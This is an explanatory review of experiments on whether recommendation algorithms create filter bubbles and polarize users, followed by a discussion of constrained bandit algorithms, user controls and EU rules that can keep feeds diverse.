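Some of the experiments below narrowed feeds slightly for a short time, others widened them, and others switched a platform's algorithm on or off. None gave people a feed of only one type of content for months.

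### Half an hour of one-sided recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built a website that looked like YouTube, with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Participants watched up to five videos, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. Two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched in the balanced version, and three did in the slanted version. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates started with one from a random side.

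The slanted version was only slightly narrower than the balanced one. Its 75/25 menus had an effective number of types of 1.75, compared with 2 for an even split. The slant also favored the side of the last video watched, so choosing one video from the other side reversed it. Someone who started with a liberal video and then chose at random would have a 75% chance of picking a liberal video at the first choice, 62.5% at the second, 56% at the third and 53% at the fourth. The average over the four choices is 62%, compared with 50% in the balanced version.

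The slanted version did change what participants watched. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. Liu and colleagues measured opinions on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). In three experiments of this kind, they found only two significant effects of the slant on opinions, both in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Conservatives moved 0.03 further in the conservative direction, and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05 further. The researchers found no consistent effects on affective polarization or trust in the media.

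The three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04. An effect of 0.04 is equivalent to 16% of participants moving one step on every five-point question. The experiments would therefore probably have detected much larger average effects.

The scale was sensitive enough to detect an effect of the first video. Among moderates who used the slanted version, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. There was no clear difference among moderates who used the balanced version. This pattern is consistent with a small effect of one-sided feeds, but a significant difference in one group and not in the other doesn't prove that the two groups differ.

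A fourth experiment came closer to a single-type feed. Participants couldn't choose videos and instead watched a fixed series from one side of the minimum-wage debate. Series that became more extreme had no more effect than series that didn't. But moderates who watched a conservative series ended up modestly more conservative than those who watched a liberal one. The experiment compared two opposite single-type feeds, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a mixed one.

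Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 people, although their main analyses of the first three experiments cover only 6,044 after exclusions. Viewing sessions averaged 23 minutes, which is long for this kind of research. When they reviewed a decade of similar experiments in the journal *PNAS*, the median exposure was 101 seconds, and many such short exposures had changed opinions. But 23 minutes is very short compared with years of using YouTube, and they stress that they can't rule out long-term effects.

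### News recommendations in Germany and the United States

In *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test*, Ludwig, Müller and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment using written news about migration, with 1,786 participants in Germany and 1,306 in the United States. Participants repeatedly chose one of six articles to read. One recommender favored articles that people with a similar political orientation had liked in an earlier survey. A balanced recommender took half of these picks from articles that people with other orientations had liked. Both also favored articles similar to those the participant had already chosen. A control group got random articles.

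The like-minded recommender increased ideological polarization among moderates in both countries. The reported effect of 0.17 points is somewhat too high for any real participant, because it assumes a political extremity of 0 and the scale starts at 1. The paper's figures imply an effect of 0.13 points in Germany and 0.14 in the United States for someone in the political center, or about 0.19 SD, and about 0.1 SD for a participant of average extremity. The recommender had no significant effect on affective polarization.

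Ludwig and colleagues conclude that only moderates responded. The estimated effect is smaller for people with more extreme views, but this trend is not statistically significant, so they may have responded too.

It is also unclear whether one-sidedness caused the effect, because the two recommenders differed less than planned. With the like-minded recommender, left-leaning Germans read an average of 2.84 articles that their own group had liked, compared with 2.82 with the balanced recommender and 1.22 in the control group. The difference between the recommenders was large only for right-leaning participants. If reading such articles polarizes people, the balanced recommender should have had nearly the same effect as the like-minded one in the other groups. Its estimated effect was smaller and not significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show a clear difference between the two recommenders.

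The balanced recommender affected how Germans felt about political parties. Compared with random articles, it lowered affective polarization by about 5 points out of 100 for people in the political center. For people at the far ends of the political scale, the estimate was an increase of about 2 points. The recommender had no significant effect in the United States.

### Widening the feed

In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of broadening people's feeds, partly because deliberately narrowing them raises ethical concerns. Their experiment was one of several that academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, ran together around the 2020 US election.

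In a three-month experiment, Facebook ranked posts lower in some users' feeds if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's political leaning. These posts made up 36.2% of what those users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers surveyed 23,377 users and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more in either direction.

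The Facebook experiment could have missed an effect as small as the one Ludwig and colleagues estimate for an average participant, about 0.1 SD, so the two results are compatible.

People's political reading also changed less than the headline figures suggest. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median US user saw, and a little over half of those came from like-minded sources. By a rough calculation, cutting those like-minded political posts by a third would remove just over 1% of the feed. Posts from politically neutral sources replaced more of the lost content than posts from the other side did. Nyhan and colleagues reduced all content from like-minded sources, partly because they argue that posts about other subjects can also carry political signals.

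In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) widened YouTube's recommendations without the company's help. They wrote a browser extension that played a news video in a hidden tab every ten minutes, so YouTube's algorithm would learn that the user liked news. The videos came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning channels. The extension did this for two weeks and recorded what users watched for a week before and a week after.

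In the group with the hidden videos, news rose from 8% to 16% of recommendations and from 4.5% to 19% of the videos people watched. The recommendations also became more politically balanced. Another group saw a banner about the benefits of news, but it had no significant effect on how much news they watched.

Watching more news had no effect on political participation, the accuracy of people's beliefs, polarization or support for democratic norms. But the hidden videos led people to watch only about one extra news video per active day, and the treatment was short. The test of attitudes is also weaker than the test of viewing because it relates people's attitudes to how much news they watched, which was partly their own choice, instead of directly comparing the randomly assigned groups.

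### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Another Meta experiment from 2020, by Guess and colleagues, replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content they saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that two further Meta experiments, which reduced reshared posts and removed political advertisements, didn't affect polarization either.

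The experiments behind these null results switched an algorithm off, so they can't show whether people's political opinions changed when they first started using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

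The table shows the effects in standard deviations, relative to people who stayed on the feed they already used. Positive numbers mean more engagement or more conservative views, except in the last row, which combines partisanship and affective polarization.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
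| Opposition to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news opinions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

None of the effects of switching the algorithm off are statistically significant, but the first five effects of switching it on are. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

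Sample size probably doesn't explain the difference between the two directions, because the group that could switch the algorithm off was about three times as large. The reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the effect of switching it off, across all opinions combined. This excludes a shift of 0.12 SD back in the liberal direction.

### Why switching it off didn't reverse the effect

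Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The algorithm shows users posts from accounts they don't follow, and some users then follow those accounts. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so posts from the newly followed accounts keep appearing after the user switches the algorithm off.

The data fit this explanation. People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. In a chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points (60%) higher for these users than for those who had stayed on the chronological feed throughout. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

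However, none of the participants had to switch the algorithm on and then off again, which would have been a more direct test. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment were slightly older and better educated than other users, and they might also respond differently. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as their desire for control.

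The Facebook and Instagram users in the Meta studies had already used an algorithmic feed, which could have influenced both their opinions and whom they followed. Guess and colleagues' null result is therefore compatible with the algorithm having changed people's opinions earlier.

This explanation fits Nyhan and colleagues' null result less well. Their experiment directly reduced posts from friends, pages and groups that users already followed, so those connections couldn't keep the feed as it was. Explaining the result would require assuming that the opinions themselves had become stable, or that like-minded posts on Facebook had never had much influence.

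The platforms also differ. Much of the conversation on X was about politics, and its algorithm in 2023 may have promoted different content from Facebook's in 2020. Gauthier and colleagues warn that their results are specific to one platform and one period.

### A conservative tilt is not a filter bubble

The X experiment shows that a feed algorithm can change political opinions within weeks. It doesn't show that narrowing each user's feed has this effect, because the algorithm shifted everyone's feed in the same direction.

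Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political posts in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their algorithmic feeds. This made their political content more mixed, raising the effective number of political sides, calculated from the group's averages, from 1.23 to 1.36. For Republicans and independents, the conservative share rose from 52.4% to 54.2%, so the effective number stayed close to 2.

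The overall shift was conservative, which mainly fits a tilt across the whole platform. If the algorithm had polarized users by showing them more of their own side, Democrats should have become more liberal and Republicans more conservative. The shift seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, but Gauthier and colleagues note that their sample is too small to compare the groups reliably.

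The one sign of narrowing was that, among posts by political activists, the algorithm promoted each group's own side more strongly. This may have contributed to the change in opinions among Republicans and independents, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the general tilt.

The algorithm also showed users 58% fewer posts from news organizations. Judith Möller, a media researcher in Hamburg, considers this especially problematic. She points out in heise online's *Elon Musk's Opinion Machine* that users in the algorithmic group saw less content that journalists had checked and put in context. Any of these changes could have affected opinions.

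### Could longer experiments find larger effects?

A common objection to the null results is that opinions form over years, while experiments last from minutes to months. The longest experiment here, by Stray and colleagues, ran for six months around the 2024 US election. They used a browser extension to change the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. Each treated user got one of five new ranking methods. For example, one promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones, and another added news from ideologically diverse outlets.

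On average, the five methods reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, and the gap on the feeling thermometer shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the average US increase of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades. At that rate, the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. The methods had no effect on empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, or well-being.

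An earlier experiment by Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile political posts on X and narrowed the thermometer gap by 2.1 degrees after only ten days. The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so comparing them can't show how effects develop over time. But they give no evidence that a treatment of several months must have a much larger effect than a short one.

They also suggest that tone may matter more than political balance. According to an expert comment on Piccardi and colleagues' study, published by Science Media Centre Spain, changing people's ideological exposure often does little, whereas reducing hostility between the parties has a measurable effect. In Stray and colleagues' study, the ranking method that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones had a significant effect by itself. But so did the one that added diverse news, so political balance may still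 matter.

Six months is much shorter than the time many people have spent on these platforms. The researcher Philipp Lorenz-Spreen told heise online that judging long-term effects would require significantly larger field experiments. Those experiments would also have to follow people new to an algorithmic feed, because the X results suggest that the feed's first effects may be hard to detect later.

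### What an average can hide

The average effect can be small even when the effect on a few people is large. Suppose slanted recommendations moved 2% of viewers by half the length of Liu and colleagues' opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else. The average effect would be 1% of the scale's length, too small for their experiments to detect reliably. But 2% of YouTube's more than 2 billion monthly users is over 40 million people.

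Liu and colleagues looked for stronger effects by age, education, political interest and YouTube use, and found none. Nyhan and colleagues also found no significant differences by political ideology, digital literacy or previous exposure to like-minded content. These checks make it less likely that a large, easily identifiable group reacts strongly, but they can't rule out strong reactions in a small group that differs in some other way.

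The average effect of a more balanced feed may also be small if the feed makes some people more tolerant and annoys others. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites an experiment by Bail and colleagues in which seeing opposing views increased hostility between partisans. Ludwig and colleagues' German results hint at such opposite reactions, since the balanced recommender had opposite estimated effects on moderates and on people at the political extremes.

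Another limit of randomly assigning individuals is that it changes a few thousand feeds while everyone else's stay the same. If a platform changed its algorithm for all users, each user's friends would also see different posts, and people who make content would adapt to what the new algorithm rewards. Stray and colleagues expect that their ranking methods would reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone. By the same reasoning, experiments on individuals could underestimate the harm from an algorithm that narrows everyone's feed.

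### Effects other than polarization

Polarization may also be the wrong outcome to measure. On X, views on policy and current events changed, while partisanship and affective polarization didn't. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The Facebook experiments measured more than party loyalty, but an experiment that measured only feelings about the parties would have missed the main effect on X.

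A feed that narrows to sport or cooking would more plausibly reduce people's knowledge of public affairs. The experiments that added news to feeds are the closest test of this, and their results are mixed. Stray and colleagues found no effect on news knowledge when they pooled all five ranking methods, only one of which was designed to increase it. Yu and colleagues found no improvement in the accuracy of people's beliefs, but they cite a field experiment by Altay, Hoes and Wojcieszak in which following news on Instagram or WhatsApp increased people's knowledge, trust and the accuracy of their beliefs.

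## Keeping several types in the feed

The most direct way to keep a click-maximizing feed from concentrating on one type of content is to limit each type's share. Celis and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum share of the sampling distribution for each type. Within these limits, the algorithm can still learn what a reader likes and show more of it.

### Floors and caps

The designer chooses a floor and a cap for each type. In every round and for every user, the distribution must satisfy

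floor for the type ≤ total probability of its articles ≤ cap for the type

Suppose each of two types has a floor of 25% of impressions. User S clicks on 10% of type A articles and 2% of type B articles, so the feed that gets the most clicks within these limits is 75% A and 25% B. It gets 80 clicks per 1,000 impressions, compared with 100 for an all-A feed. User W clicks on 5% of type A articles and 4% of type B articles, so the same mix gets 47.5 clicks instead of 50. With two types, the expected loss in clicks per impression is the floor times the difference between the two click rates. A floor therefore reduces clicks only slightly for readers who like both types about equally. It reduces them most for readers like S, whose feeds would otherwise narrow fastest.

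The expected number of clicks is still a weighted average of click rates, so the best distribution is still at a corner of the allowed set, which the limits make smaller. With three types and floors of 10%, the triangle of possible distributions shrinks, and each of its corners gives one type 80% and the others 10% each, an effective number of types of 1.9. Adding a cap of 60% cuts off those corners. The best feed then gives 60% to the reader's favorite type, 30% to the second favorite and 10% to the third, which raises the effective number to 2.5.

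The limits apply to the probability of showing each type, so they don't guarantee that every screen will contain both. With a floor of 25%, a screen of ten articles will contain none of the weaker type about 6% of the time.

### Learning within the limits

Celis and colleagues propose two algorithms. The simpler one, Constrained-ε-Greedy, needs a fallback distribution that lies safely inside the allowed set. For two types with floors of 25%, an even split would do. The algorithm then works as follows:

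1. Set the estimated click rate of every article to zero.
2. In round t, calculate ε from the falling schedule introduced earlier, min(1, 4/(r d² t)). With limits, r is the fallback's distance from the edge of the allowed set, and d is a number no larger than the best corner's lead in expected reward over the second-best corner.
3. Find the allowed distribution with the highest estimated reward. If no article belongs to two types, this is easy: give each type its floor, then give the rest to the best type until it reaches its cap, then to the next best. Within each type, all the probability goes to the article with the highest estimate.
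4. Mix this distribution with the fallback, in the proportions 1 − ε and ε, and draw an article from the mixture.
5. Record whether the reader clicks.
6. Update the estimate for the article shown and go back to step 2.

For user S, step 3 gives 75% A and 25% B once A's estimate is higher than B's. If ε is 0.1, step 4 changes this to 72.5% and 27.5%. Both distributions in the mixture are within the limits, so the mixture is too, even while the algorithm is still learning.

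The schedule in step 2 is very conservative. The corners for S are 75% A and 25% A, which earn 8% and 4%, so d is at most 0.04, and r is 0.25. The algorithm would use the even split for the first 10,000 impressions, or 200 days at 50 articles a day, compared with the 1,250 impressions the same formula gave without limits. Celis and colleagues used ε = 10/t in their experiments instead.

The second algorithm, L1-OFUL, is more like UCB. It keeps a region around its estimates containing the click rates that are still plausible given the data. It chooses the allowed distribution that would get the most clicks under the most favorable rates in that region. With the usual rounded region, this step is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it quickly in every case. L1-OFUL uses a region with flat sides and 2k corners, where k is the number of articles, so it only has to repeat the calculation in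 step 3 once for each corner.

Both algorithms come with a bound on regret, which here means the reward lost compared with the best allowed distribution. If g is the best corner's lead over the second-best, the bounds grow in proportion to

Constrained-ε-Greedy: ln T / (r g²)

L1-OFUL: (k/g) × ((ln T)² + k ln T + k² ln ln T)

Constrained-ε-Greedy has the better bound when there are many rounds or many articles, but halving g quadruples its bound and only about doubles L1-OFUL's. Neither bound includes the clicks lost to the limits themselves. For User S, that loss is 20 clicks per 1,000 impressions, and it continues for as long as the limits are in place.

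### What the limits cost in tests

The first test used the two synthetic types with four articles each. The best article has an average reward of 0.82 in the preferred type and 0.72 in the other. With floors of 25%, the best possible reward is

0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.795

This is 3% less than the 0.82 that a feed without limits would earn. An even split would earn 0.77, which is 6% less than 0.82. Over 1,000 rounds, both algorithms did about as well as the best allowed distribution.

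The loss is small partly because the algorithms also learn which article of the weaker type is best. If the system filled the weaker type's 25% with random articles of that type, the reward would drop to about 0.73. The loss is also small because the gap between the types in this example is small compared with the rewards. The same floor reduces user S's clicks by 20% because S likes type B much less than type A.

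The second test used real reading records from the YOW study, in which 24 paid users read 5,921 articles over four weeks. Celis and colleagues kept 3,403 articles that fit exactly one of seven types, such as science, politics or sports, and 21 users who had read at least 100 of those articles. The simulated feed had 81 arms, matching the average number of different articles that people read in a day.

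The simulated rewards combined article ratings with the share of each user's reading that belonged to each type. Celis and colleagues assumed that an article of a type the user had never read would earn no reward. They call this assumption pessimistic, and it probably overstates how much the limits reduce the reward. A personalized recommender had suggested the articles in the original study, so some users may have read no sports because they saw none. Only three of the 21 users did at least 5% of their reading in sports, but sports articles got an average rating of 3.59 out of 5, slightly above the overall average of 3.54.

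Celis and colleagues measure how strict the limits are by the *risk difference*, the largest difference they allow between two users' shares of the same type. If all types have the same limits, the risk difference is at most the cap minus the floor. Keeping it below 1 − x reduces revenue by roughly 20x% for x below ½, so keeping it below 0.6 would reduce revenue by about 8%. This estimate probably comes from the YOW data, since the reduction is only about 6x% in the synthetic example. Under the strictest limits, the algorithms did little better than a baseline that picked articles at random, because much of the feed had to come from types with no reward.

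When the limits weren't too strict, caps earned more than floors for the same risk difference, but floors kept more variety. With seven types, a cap of 50% gives a risk difference of 0.5, and the best feed splits evenly between the reader's two favorite types. A floor of about 7% for every type gives the same risk difference and keeps all seven types in the feed. The effective number of types is 2 under the cap and 4.3 under the floors.

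Constrained-ε-Greedy earned more reward than L1-OFUL under most limits and was much faster. With a cap of 6/7 on each type, it ran 2,000 rounds in 3.9 seconds, while L1-OFUL took 187.7 seconds. Learning was harder than in the synthetic test because there were 81 articles instead of eight. Even without limits, L1-OFUL earned about 0.05 less than the best possible reward.

Balanced News, Kapoor and colleagues' search page with liberal and conservative articles, shows readers an ordinary feed beside one with limits. Both feeds start with popular articles and then adapt to the user's clicks, but the limited feed must stay between 20% and 80% liberal by default. Users can change these limits with sliders. A later version, *A dashboard for controlling polarization in personalization*, also shows users the political leaning of the news they have read.

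These studies measure how much limits reduce a bandit's reward. They do not measure how concentrated any deployed feed is, so a small reduction is not evidence that bandits narrow real feeds.

### Tying each reader's minimum to everyone's feed

Fixed limits can force content on people that nobody wants. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, also ask how a regulator would compare a floor for fashion with one for major world events. In their alternative, each reader's minimum depends on what the platform shows everyone:

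reader's probability for a type ≥ γ × average probability for that type over all readers

The number γ ranges from 0, which puts no limit on personalization, to 1, which gives everyone the same distribution. The limit still allows the platform to leave a type out of everyone's feed.

Borgs and colleagues first considered a simpler rule, which keeps every reader's distribution within a distance Δ of the average, but it put the whole burden on the minority. Suppose 70 readers like only type A and 30 like only type B, and the platform maximizes total reward. The table compares the two rules.

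| Rule | Feed of the 70 A-readers | Feed of the 30 B-readers | Total reward per round (at most 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each share within 20 percentage points of the average (Δ = 0.2) | 100% A | 71% A, 29% B | 78.6 |
| Each share at least half the average (γ = 0.5) | 85% A, 15% B | 35% A, 65% B | 79.0 |

Under the first rule, the platform has to make the two groups' feeds more alike, and it loses less by changing 30 feeds than 70. Borgs and colleagues call this "tyranny of the majority". The second rule spreads the burden more evenly with about the same total loss, although B-readers still see more unwanted content than A-readers.

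The rule limits how much readers' feeds can differ, but a high γ can reduce the variety in every feed. At γ = 1, all readers must get the same distribution. The corner argument then implies that the platform maximizes its reward by showing everyone only the type with the highest total reward. In the example, this already happens once γ exceeds about 0.71, and type B disappears.

Borgs and colleagues also consider replacing the strict limit with a penalty proportional to how far the platform falls below a reader's minimum. In one version, an auditor calculates the penalty from the content readers saw, because an outsider usually can't observe the platform's probabilities.

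The platform also has to learn what readers like. With n readers and k types, regret grows at most like n√(kT) for γ below 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. At γ = 1, the bound drops to √(nkT), because the platform only has to learn which type gets the most clicks overall, not each reader's taste. A smaller regret doesn't mean more clicks, because regret is measured against the best allowed feed, which also gets worse as γ rises.

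Borgs and colleagues tested the rule on real preferences, using 58 people's MovieLens ratings of 18 genres. They compared people who preferred romance films with people who preferred thrillers. The two groups' recommendations grew more alike as γ rose, but became identical only when it reached about 0.9. For horror and thriller, which are more similar genres, the recommendations became identical at about 0.6. Under the penalty version, the total reward fell only slightly, though somewhat more when all 18 genres were included.

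This small loss may not carry over to news. The calculation used each person's average rating for a genre as the reward, and people mostly rate films they chose to watch. Someone who gives thrillers an average of 4 stars and romance films 3.5 would lose only 12.5% of the reward by switching completely from thrillers to romance. A reader's click rates for two types of news can differ much more. The calculation also started from known preferences, so it leaves out the reward that a platform would lose while learning them.

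### Exploration as a floor

An algorithm that never stops exploring, such as ε-greedy with a fixed ε, also keeps every type in the feed. But using exploration to keep a type's share large sacrifices a lot of reward. To guarantee each type 25% in the synthetic example, the algorithm would have to pick at random half of the time. If it picks among all eight articles, the average reward is 0.66, compared with 0.795 for a floor of 25%. Random picks include many weak articles, while a floor lets the algorithm choose the best article of each type.

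The share of the feed that exploration gives a type also depends on how much of the pool belongs to that type. Only 3 of the 81 articles in the YOW simulation were about sports. If the algorithm picked articles at random in 10% of rounds, this would guarantee sports only about 0.4% of the feed. Adding new articles doesn't solve this if most of them belong to types that are already common in the pool.

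Constrained-ε-Greedy separates the two purposes. It explores less as its estimates improve, but the floors stay in place. Unlike floors, random picks keep testing articles the algorithm currently rates low, so they can correct errors in those ratings.

### Letting readers change the mix

A platform can let each reader set the limits instead of fixing them for everyone. In their 2019 conference paper, Celis and colleagues present this as the main way to use their limits. It widens a feed only if readers use the controls and ask for more variety.

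In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested user controls on a recommender for political news. In late 2021, 102 American voters each rated 30 articles in about an hour. All could vote articles up or down. Half also had sliders for 11 topics, such as abortion or taxes. The sliders showed how much of each topic the system was recommending and the average political stance of those recommendations, and users could move them.

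The stance scale ran from −2 (strongly liberal) to +2 (strongly conservative), and *extremeness* was the average distance from zero. The researchers divided users into three groups by how extreme their recommendations were at the start. With sliders, extremeness fell by 0.43 in the middle group and 0.40 in the most extreme group, while it hardly changed for similar users without sliders. In the least extreme group, it rose by 0.15 with sliders and fell by 0.12 without them. These differences are statistically significant individually, but not after correcting for the number of tests.

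Political diversity fell about equally in both groups, by 0.17 with sliders and 0.16 without, on an entropy scale from 0 to 1. This means the effective number of political stances, out of five, fell by about 24% with sliders and 23% without. Many users therefore moved their feeds towards the center without making them more varied.

The sliders' design may partly explain this. A feed with an average stance of zero may consist entirely of centrist articles or of an equal mix of strongly liberal and strongly conservative ones. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues note that users couldn't ask for both sides of a topic. The sliders in Balanced News set a minimum for each side, so they can't produce this result unless the user lowers the minimum to zero.

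The study also can't show how many people would use such sliders by choice, because it sent participants to the slider page after every five ratings. In an experiment with 248 people, Moeller, Löcherbach and colleagues found that few people made much use of the controls on a news recommender, and that the controls made people feel more in control but not more satisfied.

Readers may notice that their feed is repetitive but not know what to ask for. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) gave 28 people feeds in which two or three categories made up about 80% of the posts. One group had a chat box where they could request changes. After five minutes, half of that group hadn't opened it, and most of those people later said they hadn't known what to write. The other group had an assistant that first described the feed and then offered options to click on, such as more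 travel posts or a surprise. This group browsed 7.4 categories in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 in the chat group and 2.8 with an ordinary feed.

This was a short laboratory test, and the instructions mentioned that participants could change a repetitive feed. It still suggests that low use of a control doesn't always mean people are happy with what they see.

### Switching off profiling

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires a different kind of control. For each recommender system, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one option that doesn't use profiling. In a complaint against Meta, the German civil rights organization Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025) explains that with this option, a user's online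 behavior determines neither the content nor its order.

The law sets no minimum for any type of content. According to The Star's *Europe is cracking down on Big Tech* (2023), TikTok's version of the option shows videos popular locally and around the world. That feed doesn't adapt to the user, but it could still be mostly entertainment. A chronological feed isn't necessarily varied either. In the X experiment, Democrats' chronological feeds were less politically mixed than their algorithmic ones.

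Most of the legal disputes so far concern whether users can find the option and keep it on. Article 27(3) requires direct and easy access to it. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) describes a case that the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom brought against Meta. Facebook and Instagram went back to the profiled feed whenever users reopened the app or moved to another section. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to remember users' choice and make the option easier to find.

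Meta made the changes for most Dutch users on January 6, 2026. In its *Judgment* of March 10, 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Bits of Freedom had also complained that choosing the option removed some of the apps' functions, but hadn't asked for an order on this point, so the court didn't rule on it. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

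Other platforms face similar criticism. DSA Observatory's *Investigation* found that access to non-profiled feeds was limited on TikTok and Snapchat as well as Facebook. In March 2026, the digital rights network EDRi filed a complaint about YouTube with the Belgian regulator (*Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd*, 2026).

Little public evidence exists on how many people use the option. In August 2025, the European Commission invited bids for research into, among other things, how often users switch to it. Nearly a year later, Fabbri still considered it an open question whether users would make use of more control.

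In a YouGov survey of 4,182 adults in France, Germany and Ireland, 61% wanted platforms to stop profiling people by default and 9% were opposed, according to a 2024 press release from the campaign group People v. Big Tech. But support for a different default doesn't show how many people would look for a setting and change it. Few may do so, judging by other optional tools. KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) reports that Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional feature reminding them to take a break.

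Usage figures from before the Dutch changes would also be a poor measure of demand, because even people who chose the option soon lost it. Comparing Dutch users with those in other EU countries could show how much the easier access affects use of the option.

### Who chooses the types?

Limits require someone to sort the content and decide how much of each type is enough. Balanced News takes its political labels from AllSides, a website that mainly rates whole outlets, so a weather report from a liberal newspaper could count towards the liberal share. Borgs and colleagues expect that a regulator's decisions about which types deserve a minimum would be divisive.

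Letting users set the limits avoids this problem, but users can choose limits so wide that they have no effect. Kapoor and colleagues call the choice of limits an important open problem, partly because asking users may not always be feasible or desirable.

The rule by Borgs and colleagues doesn't require a separate minimum for each type, but it still requires a list of types, and it treats them all alike. If a hate group is large enough to affect the average, everyone must see some content that the group likes. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can't distinguish such a group from a minority that deserves protection.

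### Sameness within a type

A floor guarantees a type of content a minimum share of the feed, but it doesn't control which articles of that type appear. Celis and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the system can still choose the articles of each type that suit the reader best. But if politics makes up 25% of the feed, all of those articles could be about one election.

When the types are political, this freedom could also defeat the purpose of the floor. To fill a liberal reader's conservative share, the algorithm looks for the conservative articles the reader is most likely to click on. These might be articles in which conservatives criticize their own party, or articles about food and travel from a conservative newspaper. The feed would then meet the floor while showing little that challenges the reader's views.

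Finer types reduce this problem but add more floors to fit into the feed. With 50 types, a floor of 1% each takes up half the feed. Someone with two or three interests would then get many articles about subjects they don't care about.

### Shown is not read

Readers can skip the articles a floor adds to their feeds. With a floor of 25%, user S sees 250 type B articles per 1,000 impressions but opens only five of them, along with 75 type A articles. The effective number of types is 1.75 in the feed but only about 1.3 among the articles S opens. For user W, who likes the types almost equally, the effective number among opened articles is still about 1.7. The people whose feeds change most under a floor therefore gain the least variety in what they read. They may still learn something from the headlines they scroll past, which click records don't capture.

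The estimates of lost clicks also assume that readers keep using the feed and that their click rates stay the same. If unwanted articles drive user S away, the platform loses more than the 20 clicks per 1,000. If S gets bored with type A, the floor may leave total clicks unchanged or even increase them. In the earlier example of boredom, a feed with 25% B would get twice as many clicks as an all-A feed.

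Some people pay attention to new types of content. In the experiment by Xie and Qi, people who had clicked on the assistant's suggestions looked at each newly added post for 4.8 seconds on average, compared with 2.3 seconds for posts from the original feed. But they had helped choose the new direction, so people may not respond the same way to a floor that a platform or regulator imposes.
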